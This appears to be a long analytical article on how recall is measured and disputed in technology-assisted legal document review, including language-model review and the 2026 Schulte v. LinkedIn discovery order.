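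The table gives the recall of the commercial tool under each method. The averages are simple means of the six published figures.

| Category | Cross-sample of both tools | Elusion test, original reviewers | Elusion test, different reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 88% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 25% | 40% | 32% |
| 7 | 43% | 67% | 93% |
| 9 | 59% | 91% | 40% |
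| Average | 57% | 70% | 69% |

The original reviewers' elusion test gave a higher recall figure than the cross-sample in five of the six categories, and the average gap was 13 points. Part of the gap comes from relevant documents that people read and rejected, which only the cross-sample counts. So the 13 points don't measure how much more leniently the reviewers treated their own work.

The published figures are also not entirely consistent. ACEDS quotes a companion paper on the same tests with lower cross-sample results, including 69% instead of 88% for what appears to be category 3. The ACEDS article lists five categories in which the elusion test overstated recall but omits category 4, in which the test understated it. Both papers show the same overall direction, but the size of the gap in any one category is uncertain.

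The last column is more surprising. On average, a different pair of reviewers, who might be expected to correct for bias, produced almost the same recall figure as the first pair. In individual categories, the second pair's figure could be much higher or much lower. The widest gap was in category 10, which had no cross-sample. Recall there was 89% based on the original reviewers' elusion test and 15% based on the other pair's. If both calculations started from the same number of documents found, the second pair must have judged more than 40 times as large a share of the discard pile to be relevant.

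Category 10 was also the one in which partners had agreed most often, on 97% of shared documents. Comparing partners' decisions had not shown that a second pair would read the category so differently.

Category 6 shows the opposite problem. Its ambiguous definition caused trouble throughout the review, yet the two elusion tests put recall at 98% and 100%. According to Harbison and colleagues, the wording was so loose that reviewers could justify rejecting almost every document in the sample. Both teams reported high recall because the same loose wording let them find few or no relevant documents.

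### The incentive to find nothing

Each document that lawyers call responsive in an elusion sample lowers the reported recall. Suppose a review has found 40,000 responsive documents and left 960,000 unread, and the lawyers sample 1,500 of the unread ones. A strict reader who calls two of these responsive will report recall of 97%. A more generous reader who calls 20 responsive will report 76%, although the two readers disagree on little more than 1% of the sample.

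Harbison and colleagues think that reviewers respond to this incentive "consciously or unconsciously" by applying a stricter standard to the elusion sample than they did during the review. If so, the recall formula adds a count of found documents based on a broad reading of the request to a count of missed documents based on a narrow one.

Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, compare lawyers who know that the software has already rejected a document to Clever Hans, a horse whose handler claimed it could do arithmetic. When experts tested the horse, it answered correctly only if the questioner knew the answer, because it was responding to the questioner's unintended cues. Knowing the software's decision gives a lawyer a similar cue, whatever the lawyer's motives.

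The mix of documents may also affect judgment. During a TAR 2.0 review, people see batches full of relevant documents, but in an elusion sample, drawn from the discarded documents, they see almost none. Harbison and colleagues had the impression that barristers were more willing to accept doubtful documents when the batches contained many relevant ones. Earlier research that Cormack and Grossman cite points the other way, so the direction of the effect is unclear.

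The researchers had a stake in the results. The tests were meant to make Cormack and Grossman's tool acceptable in court, and it had higher recall than the commercial tool in all six categories, averaging about 77% against 57%. They also benefit from finding that a competitor's recommended test inflates the competitor's recall. This objection applies less to the evidence about reviewers, because the researchers saw reviewers drift with both tools, and the figures of 89% and 15% come from two teams judging the discards of a single tool.

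Guha, Henderson and Zambrano warn in *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (2022) that a party could also deliberately bias its own review, though they think the right review processes can prevent it.

### Hiding the score from the judge

The blind coding in the *Broiler Chicken* order was one answer to this incentive. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) take the idea further in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, using the Irish case as an illustration. They propose two designs that build blind judgments into the TAR process and compare the recall of the TAR review with the recall that people would have achieved by reading everything.

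Building the judgments into the process has an advantage over collecting them in a separate validation exercise at the end. Even if coders cannot tell where each document came from, they know during a final exercise that the review is over and that its score is at stake. The exercise also happens months after coders read the first documents, and the team's view of the case may have changed by then.

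The comparison with manual review follows from the researchers' view of recall. Cormack and colleagues hold that a recall estimate is valid only if the judgments behind it are independent of the review, and even then useful only for comparing methods. Harbison and colleagues write that nobody should use recall alone as an acceptance standard, even with blind and independent judges. This is hard to reconcile with the 70% to 80% recall range in Grossman's own court orders, although those orders also told the parties to look at what the missed documents contained.

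When a software review is compared with manual review, the requesting party learns that the software did about as well as people would have, which is the standard Roitblat and colleagues proposed in 2010. The party still doesn't know how much is missing.

Measured recall also tends to be lower when an independent expert judges the sample, because experts disagree about relevance. Grossman and Cormack therefore describe 65% recall with 65% precision as a good result under research conditions. A majority vote of three experts might reach 75% on both. A review with 65% recall according to an independent expert may therefore be better than one with 90% recall according to its own lawyers. An opponent cannot compare the two figures without knowing who judged each sample.

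### The same expert, two years later

Even an expert who judges his own work blind will not fully agree with himself. Cormack and Grossman studied Roger Christman, a senior records archivist for the state of Virginia, in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (2017). He had read 401,960 emails from Governor Tim Kaine's administration to decide which ones the public could see. For each email, he decided whether it fell under a legal hold (an instruction to preserve documents) concerning the shooting at Virginia Tech, whether it was an archival record, and whether the law restricted access to it.

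More than two years later, Christman reread a sample of 2,798 of the emails without seeing his earlier decisions. The researchers chose the sample to include many emails on which the software had disagreed with him, and weighted the results to represent the whole collection. His two sets of decisions overlapped by 81% for the legal hold, 60% for archival records and 64% for restricted records. These overlaps are much higher than those between different reviewers, but they come from a conscientious official repeating his own work.

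If Christman had selected equal numbers of emails each time, the overlaps would mean that his first review had recall of about 89%, 75% and 78% when measured against his second. The last two figures fall within the 70% to 80% range that courts treat as consistent with an adequate review, even though he was an expert who had read every email.

Two months after the second reading, Christman reviewed the 901 emails on which his first two decisions differed, again without seeing those decisions. He sometimes sided with his first answer and sometimes with his second, leaning toward "not relevant", and remarked that "this was a challenging review". The researchers treated his third answer as correct. They did not ask him to reconsider emails on which he had agreed with himself, so any mistake he made twice counted as correct. He also recalled some of the themes in the emails, which probably raised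 his agreement with himself.

The study also simulated a remedy in which the software ranked the emails and learned from Christman's original decisions. When he and the software disagreed about an email, his second decision served as another opinion. Measured against the final answers, this method had an average recall of 93% and precision of 88%, and it required a person to read about 137,000 emails per question. Christman's original reading of everything had 95% recall and 83% precision, and it required reading about 310,000 emails. The difference in recall was not statistically significant. The method saved little reading for archival records, where a person still had to read 332,410 of 381,819 emails because so many were relevant.

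### Documents that people read and rejected

The 2017 paper distinguishes system recall from end-to-end recall, which helps explain why two honestly reported recall figures for the same review can differ. System recall counts a relevant document as found once the software shows it to a reviewer, while end-to-end recall also requires the reviewer to mark it relevant.

Cormack and Grossman simulated reviews of 567,528 documents on 49 subjects from the fourth TREC. They scored the reviews against the primary assessors' decisions and used two other assessors' decisions as the reviewer's. The software showed the simulated reviewer an average of 94% of the relevant documents, and the reviewer had to look at only 4% of the collection. After the reviewer judged those documents, recall fell to 55%. Reading all 567,528 documents would have produced about the same recall, 57%, because disagreement between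 assessors, not the search, limited recall. When a second assessor settled the cases where the software and the reviewer disagreed, recall rose to 64%, but this took about 750 more judgments per subject.

A June 2026 study by four people from the law firm Redgrave found a similar gap in a review by contract lawyers. The collection held 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry, and the lawyers read 34,409 of them in the order that a TAR 2.0 tool suggested. According to the study, as quoted by ACEDS, the tool reported 100% recall because a sample of the discard pile contained no responsive documents. An expert then judged a random sample of the whole collection blind, and recall on that basis was 64%.

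Cormack and Grossman (2026) analyzed the same data in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*. The expert called 73 of the 1,000 sampled documents responsive, so the 95% interval for the 64% figure runs from 52% to 75%. The contract lawyers rejected 34% of the documents the expert accepted. No review in which those lawyers made the final decisions could have scored much above 64%, even if the software had shown them every document.

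Relatively few wrong rejections produced this result. The published percentages imply that the contract lawyers rejected about 876 of the 1,000 sampled documents, and that the expert thought about 25 of those, or 3%, were responsive. ACEDS illustrates the danger of elusion tests with a hypothetical review whose recall falls from 76% to 37%, but its example assumes that 40% of the documents people rejected were responsive. When only 7% of a collection is responsive, as here, a much lower rate of wrong rejections is enough to lose a third of the responsive documents.

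The contract lawyers' disagreements with the expert were not necessarily mistakes. The expert rejected 61% of the documents that the lawyers had accepted, so if the lawyers' decisions were the standard, the expert's recall would be 39%. Cormack and Grossman do not claim that either reading was unreasonable. The 64% figure measures how far a team of contract lawyers agreed with one expert, and a requesting party would want to know whether that expert read the requests the same way it did.

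### Documents removed before the review

Keyword culling can lower recall before the technology-assisted review begins. Suppose a collection contains 10,000 responsive documents. The producing party's keywords match 7,000 of them, and the review then finds 80% of those, or 5,600. The party can truthfully report 80% recall for the review, but it has found only 56% of the responsive documents in the collection.

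The general rule is that end-to-end recall is the product of the recall at each stage. Grossman and Cormack give an example with a third stage. If keywords keep 70% of the responsive documents, the software finds 80% of what remains, and human reviewers correctly accept 75% of what the software finds, the result is

0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42%

Overall recall is exactly the product of the recall at each stage, as long as each stage's recall is the share it keeps of the responsive documents that reach it. If the keywords keep 70% of the responsive documents, overall recall cannot exceed 70%, even with a perfect review. For two stages with equal recall to reach 75% overall, each has to keep about 87%.

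Grossman and Cormack estimate that the software alone must find 85% to 95% of the responsive documents for the whole process to find 70% to 80%. The exact numbers depend on the case, but a party that applies the 70% to 80% benchmark to the software alone is using a considerably easier test.

The federal litigation over Biomet's hip implants shows how large the loss can be. The company collected 19.5 million documents and used keywords to cut them to 3.9 million. After removing duplicates, it applied predictive coding to the remaining 2.5 million. In 2013 the plaintiffs asked Judge Miller to order Biomet to start over and apply predictive coding to the whole collection.

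Biomet had sampled the documents that its keywords excluded. It estimated, at 99% confidence, that between 0.55% and 1.33% of them were responsive, compared with between 1.37% and 2.47% of the original collection. Because the keywords had excluded 15.6 million documents, even these low percentages meant that many responsive documents were missed. At the midpoint of each range, the keywords had excluded about 147,000 of some 374,000 responsive documents and kept about 61%. Combining the extremes of the ranges would put the share kept anywhere from about 22% to 82%. If the later review had found 80% of the responsive documents that reached it, the central estimate for end-to-end recall would be a little under half.

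Miller refused the plaintiffs' request. He accepted that predictive coding might have found more if Biomet had used it instead of keywords, but he thought the likely benefit did not justify the cost, which could have run to millions of dollars. The ruling is defensible on proportionality grounds, since Biomet had already done the work. It didn't settle whether a party planning its search should filter documents by keyword before using the software. If the parties had sampled the excluded documents before the review, they would have avoided the expense of starting again.

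Some filters do not lower recall in this way. If the parties agree that only documents from 2015 to 2018 are in scope, a 2012 email is not responsive, and removing it loses nothing. A keyword filter is a guess about which documents are responsive, so it can remove some that are. Filters also reduce the cost of storing, processing and reading millions of files. That is a reason to allow a filter, but not to leave the responsive documents it removes out of the recall calculation.

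Courts have begun to require wider samples, though these may still exclude documents that keyword searches removed. In the insulin pricing litigation, Express Scripts proposed to validate its review with an elusion sample. In an April 2025 order that ACEDS quotes, Magistrate Judge Singh said she was reluctant to impose an opponent's validation method on a producing party. But she found that this proposal risked "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations" and required the *Broiler Chicken* method instead, including a sample from the "full TAR document universe". According to ACEDS, the court handling the Uber litigation had also rejected a plan to use only an elusion sample. The author of the ACEDS article has advised plaintiffs' lawyers in both cases.

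The *Insulin Pricing* order deals with documents that reviewers wrongly rejected. But if a party culls documents by keyword before TAR, a sample of the TAR universe contains none of the documents the keywords removed. To cover those documents, the parties have to sample from the collection as it stood before culling. Francis made the same point in *Diisocyanates* when he criticized a recall figure that ignored the effect of search terms.

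Sampling the excluded documents doesn't have to add much reading, because the parties can shift part of a fixed sample to them. But responsive documents are usually rarer there, so the estimate is less precise. Biomet's range of 0.55% to 1.33% corresponds to between 86,000 and 207,000 missed documents.

Researchers who survey scientific literature have the same problem, since their database searches filter papers before review. In *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a second reader rechecked 122 of the 591 papers that the survey team had excluded and restored seven. The team estimated that it had kept 98.6% of the eligible papers its searches returned, and openly stated that this did not measure how many papers the searches had missed. A producing party could easily add the same caveat to its own recall figure.

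### One figure for many requests

A lawsuit usually involves dozens of requests for production. The producing party often reviews documents for all of them together, coding each document only as responsive or not, and then reports one pooled recall figure for the whole set. If some requests have far more responsive documents than others, those requests determine that figure.

| | Responsive documents | Found | Recall |
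|---|---|---|---|
| Request A | 9,500 | 7,980 | 84% |
| Request B | 500 | 0 | 0% |
| Both requests | 10,000 | 7,980 | 80% |

Request A might cover routine sales reports, while request B covers messages in which engineers discuss a safety defect. The producing party could meet an 80% recall target without handing over any of those messages, even if it acted in good faith. Software trained mainly on sales reports will rank similar documents highly, and if the messages about the defect use different words, reviewers may never see one that could train the software to find them.

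A validation sample is unlikely to reveal the problem. Suppose the discard pile holds 980,000 documents, including the 1,520 that the review missed for request A and all 500 for request B. A random sample of 2,000 will contain about four responsive documents on average, one of them from request B. The chance that it contains none from request B is 36%. If one does appear, the lawyers may regard it as a single miss among several, since one document does not show that the review missed all the others for that request.

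A targeted search can reveal gaps that a random sample misses. In *Deal Genius v. O2COOL* (2023), a new search of the discard pile cast doubt on an earlier elusion test. Such results need not contradict each other. A random sample gives every discarded document the same chance of selection, so it can estimate the total number missed but will often contain nothing from a small group. A search for particular names or phrases can find that group directly, but it provides little information about the total. A requesting party that suspects a gap in the documents produced for one request therefore has reason to ask for both a random sample and a search of the discard pile.

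The Irish tests show how much recall can vary within one case. Measured on the cross-sample, the commercial tool's recall was 88% in one category and 25% in another, although the same team ran the reviews. Recall for Cormack and Grossman's tool ranged from 58% to 94%. A single average for either tool would have hidden its weakest category.

Measuring recall separately for each request would solve the problem in principle, but it would take a lot of reading. In a collection of one million documents, only 500, or 0.05%, answer request B. Lawyers would have to read about 28,000 random documents to find 14 of them, the smallest number that can support Lewis and colleagues' guarantee of 80% recall. They would need a further sample for any other request with equally few matching documents.

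Measuring by request also depends on people sorting documents by request, which they do badly. eDiscovery Today's *Three New TAR Articles* (2024) reprints the abstract of a related study from the Irish case. Reviewers sorted the same documents into either 55 individual requests or a smaller number of broader categories, and they were considerably slower and less consistent with the 55 requests. The researchers questioned whether this sorting was useful at all, although Irish rules require it.

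The parties could instead agree in advance on the few requests that matter most and group the rest. For each important request, the producing party could train the software separately, so that a large request did not crowd out a small one, and search the discarded documents for specific terms after the review. It could also report how many documents it found for each. These counts would not be recall estimates, and the sorting behind them would be imperfect. But if a company finds no documents for a request about a defect its engineers are known to have discussed, it should look again even if pooled recall is 80%.

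## Language models as the reviewer, 2023–2026

In the cases described so far, software learned what counted as responsive from people's coding decisions. Since 2023, researchers and vendors have instead tried giving written instructions to a large language model, a program that has learned the patterns of language from a large body of text and can follow requests in ordinary words. At least one producing party has let such a model make the final decisions on responsiveness, and in the summer of 2026 a federal court ruled on how much that party had to tell its opponent.

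### From training documents to a written prompt

Ahmadia and colleagues describe three steps. First, lawyers who know the case write a prompt, which is a set of instructions for the model on what makes a document responsive, similar to the written guidance that contract reviewers receive. The lawyers try the prompt on a small, varied group of documents and reword it where the model accepted too much or too little. Second, they run it on a random sample that people have also coded, and calculate recall, precision and elusion. Third, if the figures meet a standard they set beforehand, they apply the prompt to the whole collection.

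This order of work saves money when a method fails. A TAR 1.0 team has to code a training set before it can measure anything, but a team using a prompt can test it after coding about 1,000 documents and abandon it at little cost.

Relativity's aiR for Review, a commercial product, runs the text of each document through a language model hosted on Microsoft's Azure service and returns a recommendation, a written rationale and citations to passages in the document (ComplexDiscovery, *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*). *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it also returns a relevance score and a note of the assumptions or missing facts that could reverse the prediction.

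The producing party then decides whether lawyers will read every document the model accepts, only the borderline ones, or only samples. If they read only samples, the other side may receive documents that nobody has read for responsiveness, although lawyers may still check them for privilege.

A prompt has an advantage over a team of reviewers because the model applies the same instructions to every document. In the Irish tests, the barristers' judgments diverged as they worked. If the lawyers change their minds about what a request covers, they can edit the prompt and run it again, whereas human reviewers would have to reread the documents they had finished.

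Prompts work better for some requests than others. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 2025 case study by Tara Emory, who found that the model generally did well on issues that required a nuanced reading. It did less well on rules that depended on dates or combined several conditions, such as requiring that a document mention a certain company and discuss a certain topic.

### How a sample can mislead

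A random sample measures a language model's recall the same way it measures a trained classifier's or a person's, because the calculation does not depend on how the reviewer made its decisions. But prompting a model creates some new ways to get a misleading result.

The most likely mistake is fitting the prompt to the test sample. Suppose a prompt's true recall is 75% and the sample holds 100 responsive documents. The prompt has about a 15% chance of finding at least 80 of them. If a lawyer tries ten equally good prompts with independent results, the chance that at least one finds 80 or more is about 80%. In practice the ten prompts would give the same result on most documents, so the chance would be lower. But a lawyer who keeps the best-scoring prompt will still tend to overstate its recall.

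A lawyer who has read the sample can also write its contents into the prompt. If three sampled emails use a project's code name, the lawyer may add that name to the prompt. The model will then find those three emails, and measured recall will rise. But the model may still miss emails about the same project that use a name not in the sample.

Ahmadia and colleagues therefore say that the validation sample should be independent of any documents used to tune the model. They also quote a rule from *TAR 1 Reference Model*, a 2024 article by Emory and two others, that the person who writes the prompt should not have coded the control documents or learned what is in them. If a prompt fails validation, they advise refining it and validating it again. This is sound only if each attempt uses a new sample, which a repeated elusion test needs for the same reason.

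They think a random sample of about 1,000 documents is typically enough for the test if prevalence is adequate. At 10% prevalence, the sample holds about 100 responsive documents, and a recall estimate of 80% has a margin of error of about eight points. At 2%, it holds about 20 and the margin is about 18 points, so the team would learn little more than whether the prompt was badly wrong.

### Different answers on different days

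Roitblat and colleagues argued in 2010 that software had an advantage over people because it usually made the same decision about the same text. This is less true of a language model, which can classify a document differently when someone runs the same prompt again. Ahmadia and colleagues call the variation minor and say that models configured to always give their most likely response classify the same document consistently more often than human review teams do. The legal technology commentator Neil Cameron writes in *Legalweek's GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded* that the same prompt can produce materially different results an hour later. Neither gives a figure alongside the claim.

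Both could be right, because a small change in the overall result can still include an important document. If two runs on 200,000 documents differed on 1% of decisions, 2,000 documents would switch between relevant and not relevant. Recall would hardly change if the switches in each direction roughly balanced, so a validation sample would still give a fair estimate, but one of the 2,000 might be the most important email in the case.

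A producing party could reduce this risk by running the prompt several times and accepting any document that the model accepted at least once, though it would also collect more irrelevant documents. The variation also makes a new kind of abuse possible, in which a party runs the prompt several times and keeps the result it likes best. A party's records should therefore cover every run.

Validation applies to one prompt, one version of a model and one set of documents. Ahmadia and colleagues advise that a party may have to validate again if any of the three changes. This is a practical concern when another company hosts the model and can update it during a review. They also recommend a second validation at the end of the review in most cases, since new documents often arrive and lawyers often overrule some of the model's decisions.

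### Reasons that may not be the reasons

Older review software ranked documents without explaining why. A language model can write a paragraph explaining each decision, which helps lawyers correct the prompt. If the model rejected an email because it treated a product's name as a person's, lawyers can add a line to the prompt.

However, the explanation a model generates may not describe what actually led to its decision. Researchers call such an explanation unfaithful. Ahmadia and colleagues warn that explanations may be unfaithful and may make reviewers rely too heavily on the software. They regard explanations as an aid to quality control and say that lawyers still need rigorous sampling.

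Their own procedure for judging the sample makes this problem worse. They recommend that validators first code the sample blind, then look again at each document where they disagreed with the software, this time knowing how it classified the document. Validators may change their answers, and a log records every change. The second look can catch a tired reader's mistakes, but it also shows validators the software's answer, which blind coding was supposed to hide. If they can also see the software's rationale, they read an argument for its answer but none for their own.

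The effect on estimated recall can be large. In the earlier example of a review that found 40,000 responsive documents, recall was estimated at 76% when the reader called 20 of the sampled documents responsive. If the model's explanations persuaded that reader to withdraw ten of them, the estimate would rise to 86%. The producing party should report both figures so that its opponent can see how much the second look changed the estimate.

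### What the published tests measured

In 2024, Relativity published a study by Roshanak Omrani and colleagues. According to Ahmadia and colleagues, the model in that study had recall of about 96% and the human reviewers about 55%.

Maura Grossman, Gordon Cormack and the lawyer Jason Baron criticized this study and others in the National Law Review's *Does the LLMperor Have New Clothes?* (2024). Neither the documents nor the requests were public, and the study did not describe the collection. The prevalence of relevant documents was unusually high. Judged against a second review, which was treated as correct, the model had lower precision than the human reviewers. The study did not compare the model with any established form of TAR.

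High prevalence makes precision look better than it would be in most lawsuits. If half of a collection is responsive, a model that accepts 96% of responsive documents and 10% of the others will accept a set that is 91% responsive. If only 2% of the collection is responsive, the accepted set will be 16% responsive. A party that produced this second set without reading it would disclose about five of its own irrelevant files for each responsive one.

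Ahmadia and colleagues also describe the result in two ways. In a note, they give the recall figures of 55% and 96%. In their main text, they say that people missed about half of the responsive documents the AI system had identified. The second is a different measure because it leaves out any responsive documents that the model missed. If the study's correct answers came mainly from documents the model had accepted, the model's recall would look higher than it was.

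The low figure for people is easier to believe because other research supports it. In the 2026 study of opioid industry documents, for example, the contract lawyers had recall of 64%. Those documents are public, so other researchers can test their methods on them.

Grossman, Cormack and Baron examined two other studies, both from 2023. In one, Sumit Pai and colleagues wrote prompts to classify documents from the 2011 TREC Legal Track. TREC had already found almost all the documents they used to be relevant, so a model that accepted everything would have scored well on both recall and precision. Their results are therefore not comparable with those of the TREC teams.

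Fusheng Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, training it further on documents that people had coded. Their collection was also private. The fine-tuned model did about as well as logistic regression, a long-established statistical method, in a TAR 1.0 process. Grossman, Cormack and Baron also cite a 2022 paper by Nima Sadri and Cormack as evidence that language models had not improved on TAR 2.0.

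These studies don't establish how well a current model reviews documents. They date from 2022 to 2024, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so their results, good or bad, are hard to apply to a 2026 review. Only Omrani and colleagues compared a prompted model with human reviewers, and their employer or publisher sold the product.

### Benchmarks or a sample in each case

Grossman, Cormack and Baron proposed two steps for accepting language models. Researchers would first show that a particular tool and method worked on varied requests and collections, as TREC had done for earlier software. Each producing party that used the tool would then have to validate its own review with a sound sample, as in *Broiler Chicken*.

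They had several reasons for wanting the first step. Language models are good at tasks that rely on general knowledge, but deciding whether a document is responsive depends on the names, dates and legal issues of one case. Small changes in the format of a prompt can also produce very different answers, as Aisha Khatun found in a 2024 thesis at the University of Waterloo. They also wanted tests on new documents as well as the old TREC collections, because those collections and their answers were probably in the models' training data, and a model might do well because it had already seen the answers.

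Ahmadia and colleagues think the second step is enough. In their view, a party defends its review by measuring the system's performance and being open about how it used the system, whichever system it chose. *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, makes a similar argument and calls generative AI another predictive engine that lawyers can put into the same TAR workflow.

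Ahmadia and colleagues are right on one statistical point: if a party draws a large enough random sample and independent people judge it blind, the result is valid whether or not anyone has tested the software elsewhere. A good benchmark score would not replace that sample, because TREC's results showed that scores carry over poorly from one request to the next, and prompts are written anew for each case.

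But a benchmark can reveal weaknesses that one party's sample is too small to show. With only 20 responsive documents in the sample, nobody could tell whether the model was poor at requests that depended on dates. Benchmarks would also help a requesting party that never sees the sample results and would otherwise have no evidence about the software. The case for relying on samples alone is therefore much stronger if the producing party has to share the results.

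Both sides have commercial interests. Requiring independent benchmarks would hold back Relativity's product, while Grossman and Cormack have patents on a competing method.

### Cameron's objection

In March 2026, the Legalweek conference in New York staged a mock hearing on the use of Relativity aiR in a lawsuit. Andrew Peck, by then retired from the bench, played the judge. The other speakers included Cristin Traylor, a Relativity director and one of Ahmadia's co-authors. Peck ruled that the review was defensible because of its validation statistics.

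Cameron, who was in the audience, thought the statistics measured the wrong thing, and wrote that the profession was letting generative AI "mark its own homework". Recall and precision show whether the right documents reached the production set, but not whether the model's summaries were faithful to the documents, whether its reasons for withholding a document as privileged were correct, or whether it had steered the lawyers toward some witnesses and arguments and away from others.

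Part of this objection does not concern the requesting party, because a producing party that relies on bad summaries harms its own case and its opponent has no right to good ones. Cameron makes much the same distinction when he treats research and case strategy as internal work. His point about privilege is stronger. If a model wrongly labels a responsive email as privileged, the other side does not receive it, even though a recall figure may count it as found. A party that uses a model for privilege decisions needs to test those decisions separately.

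Cameron also wants a party that lets a model make production decisions to show that the model is at least as accurate as courts required TAR to be before they accepted it. Courts accepted TAR on less proof than this implies. In *Da Silva Moore*, Peck relied on two general studies and approved the protocol before there were any results. Asking for more now would be reasonable, but it would be a new requirement.

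### The dispute in Schulte v. LinkedIn

The first ruling came three months after the mock hearing, in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*. People who had paid for LinkedIn Premium sued the company in the federal court for the Northern District of California in January 2022, accusing it of monopolizing professional social networking and overcharging them. A proposed settlement did not win preliminary approval in 2025, and the parties resumed exchanging documents.

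An interim order already governed electronic discovery in the case. According to Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026), the parties had negotiated it in 2023, without language models in mind. Paragraph 5(a) required a party to disclose whether it intended to use TAR to filter out non-responsive documents, but did not require it to disclose any results.

On May 15, 2026, LinkedIn gave the plaintiffs 25 search strings and told them it would use Relativity aiR to review the documents that matched. The plaintiffs asked for more information on May 23. LinkedIn replied that it had used no seed or training set, that aiR was making the final decisions on responsiveness, and that people were checking samples from each category of decision. The review population was 204,444 documents.

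The plaintiffs asked the court to stop LinkedIn from using search strings before the AI review, to make it run aiR on all the files of the 19 employees whose documents were to be searched, and to make it disclose further figures. These included elusion estimates, the document error rate and the number of people checking the model's predictions. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused all three requests in an order signed on June 30 and entered on July 1.

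### Why the judge refused

Beeler dealt with the first two requests together. The plaintiffs had argued that the strings "artificially reduce[d]" the number of documents that aiR would review. She replied that they had not shown any of the 25 strings to be deficient, and had not claimed to have raised any concern when they received the strings in May. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026) explain in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* that she thought the plaintiffs should have asked for broader strings instead of an end to culling. She also cited two earlier TAR cases in which courts had accepted keyword culling, the *Biomet* litigation and *Livingston v. City of Chicago* (2020).

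Beeler's other reason was cost. Two employees' files came to about 800 gigabytes, and the files of all 19 would have run to several terabytes. Processing, hosting and human review would have been expensive. Complete Discovery Source, an e-discovery company, had been asking that spring whether cheaper AI review should change what counts as proportionate. Beeler did not rule that out, but paying for the model's decisions is only part of the cost of handling several terabytes.

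She ordered the parties to discuss the search strings within 21 days and allowed the plaintiffs to return to court if the two sides could not agree. ComplexDiscovery had found no report of a further order by early August.

The plaintiffs' all-or-nothing position on culling was easy to refuse. They could have asked for a random sample of the documents that the search strings excluded, as the plaintiffs in *City of Rockford* had done. A sample of about 2,400 documents would have cost far less than running aiR on several terabytes, and it might have supplied the evidence of deficient strings that Beeler said was missing.

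Beeler refused the request for figures for two reasons. LinkedIn had already complied with the interim order by disclosing its use of aiR, "a form of Technology Assisted Review", and answering the plaintiffs' questions. The request was also discovery on discovery, an inquiry into how an opponent searched for documents rather than into the facts of the case. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant’s Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes the rule that Beeler took from *Taylor v. Google* (2024). Such discovery is disfavored, and a party can have it only by showing a "specific deficiency" in the production, not "mere speculation".

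The only deficiency the plaintiffs identified was the size of the review population. Beeler held that a population of 204,444 documents did not by itself justify the inquiry. She was right, because that figure is a count of the documents the strings matched and doesn't measure whether the model judged them correctly.

### What nobody contested

The plaintiffs did not object to letting the model make the final decisions, so Beeler did not need to rule on it. In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, Peck and his colleague Reema Holz at the law firm DLA Piper (2026) nonetheless call the order the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final responsiveness decisions. Toal and colleagues describe the order more cautiously, noting that the court did not state that it was approving the use of AI.

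In *Schulte*, Beeler let the review continue and treated the tool as ordinary TAR, but she had no recall figure, prompt or evidence of the model's accuracy. Her order does not bind other courts. It would be misleading for a vendor to cite it as proof that a court had found the software reliable, just as it was misleading to call TAR "court-approved" after *Da Silva Moore*. Peck at least had a protocol that would show the plaintiffs the training documents and the discard sample, neither of which the plaintiffs in *Schulte* received.

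The previous December, Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal had gone less far in *Gormsen v. Meta Platforms*, declining either to require or to forbid AI-assisted review. According to ComplexDiscovery's summary of an account by the law firm Burges Salmon, the tribunal did not consider the technology experimental when it supplemented human review under rigorous checks, but doubted that language models could handle the scale and complexity of that case.

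Rule 26(g) still requires the signing lawyer to make a reasonable inquiry. ComplexDiscovery argues that when people read only samples, the inquiry consists of designing the prompt, sampling properly and keeping records. A lawyer who could not explain those choices would have trouble defending the signature, though under the *Schulte* order an opponent may never get the chance to ask about them.

### Showing a deficiency without the figures

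Lawyers and judges had argued about discovery on discovery for years before *Schulte*. Shaffer (2018), then a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, wrote in *Deconstructing “Discovery About Discovery”* that growing volumes of electronic documents had increased attention to how far parties could look into an opponent's search. The rule limiting such inquiries is sensible, because if every party could investigate every search, lawsuits would produce many more disputes about searching, and a suspicious opponent could use the process to run up costs.

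Requesting parties have difficulty showing a deficiency because the producing party holds most of the evidence. ComplexDiscovery advises them to compare a production with documents from other sources, look for employees whose files seem to be missing, and record gaps in email threads. These methods sometimes work. For example, if a LinkedIn manager negotiated by email with another company, the plaintiffs might obtain that company's copies and check whether LinkedIn produced the same messages.

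They work badly for internal documents, because nobody outside LinkedIn has copies of what two of its managers wrote to each other. A missing reply might show up if later messages in the thread quoted it and the model accepted some of them.

The rule is therefore better at catching scattered mistakes than systematic ones. A model that wrongly rejects one message in five at random will leave visible gaps in many conversations, but a model whose prompt defines the subject too narrowly may reject every message in a conversation, leaving no gap. Systematic mistakes are more serious because they can remove a whole subject from the production, and the requesting party is less likely to notice.

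Timing also made the plaintiffs' task harder. Beeler ruled about six weeks after LinkedIn disclosed its plan, and LinkedIn had described the review and quality checks as still in progress, so there may have been little production to criticize. Waiting might not have helped, because an opponent who complains after the review has ended is likely to be told that repeating it would be disproportionate.

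An elusion estimate would have let the plaintiffs estimate recall, since they already knew that the review population was 204,444 documents and would eventually have known roughly how many LinkedIn had produced. At an elusion rate of 1%, for example, recall would be 92% if the model had correctly accepted 20,000 documents, but 67% if it had correctly accepted 4,000. The estimate would cover only the documents that matched the search strings, but it would still have given the plaintiffs a reason either to stop objecting or to press for more.

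Providing the estimate would have taken little work. LinkedIn had already said that people were reviewing samples from each category, so it only needed to report what they found and how many documents they had read. If its sample of the rejected documents did not allow an elusion estimate, that would also have been worth knowing. The better argument against disclosure is that the figures could have led to further disputes about who judged the samples and how. Courts that ordered disclosure managed those disputes with a protocol.

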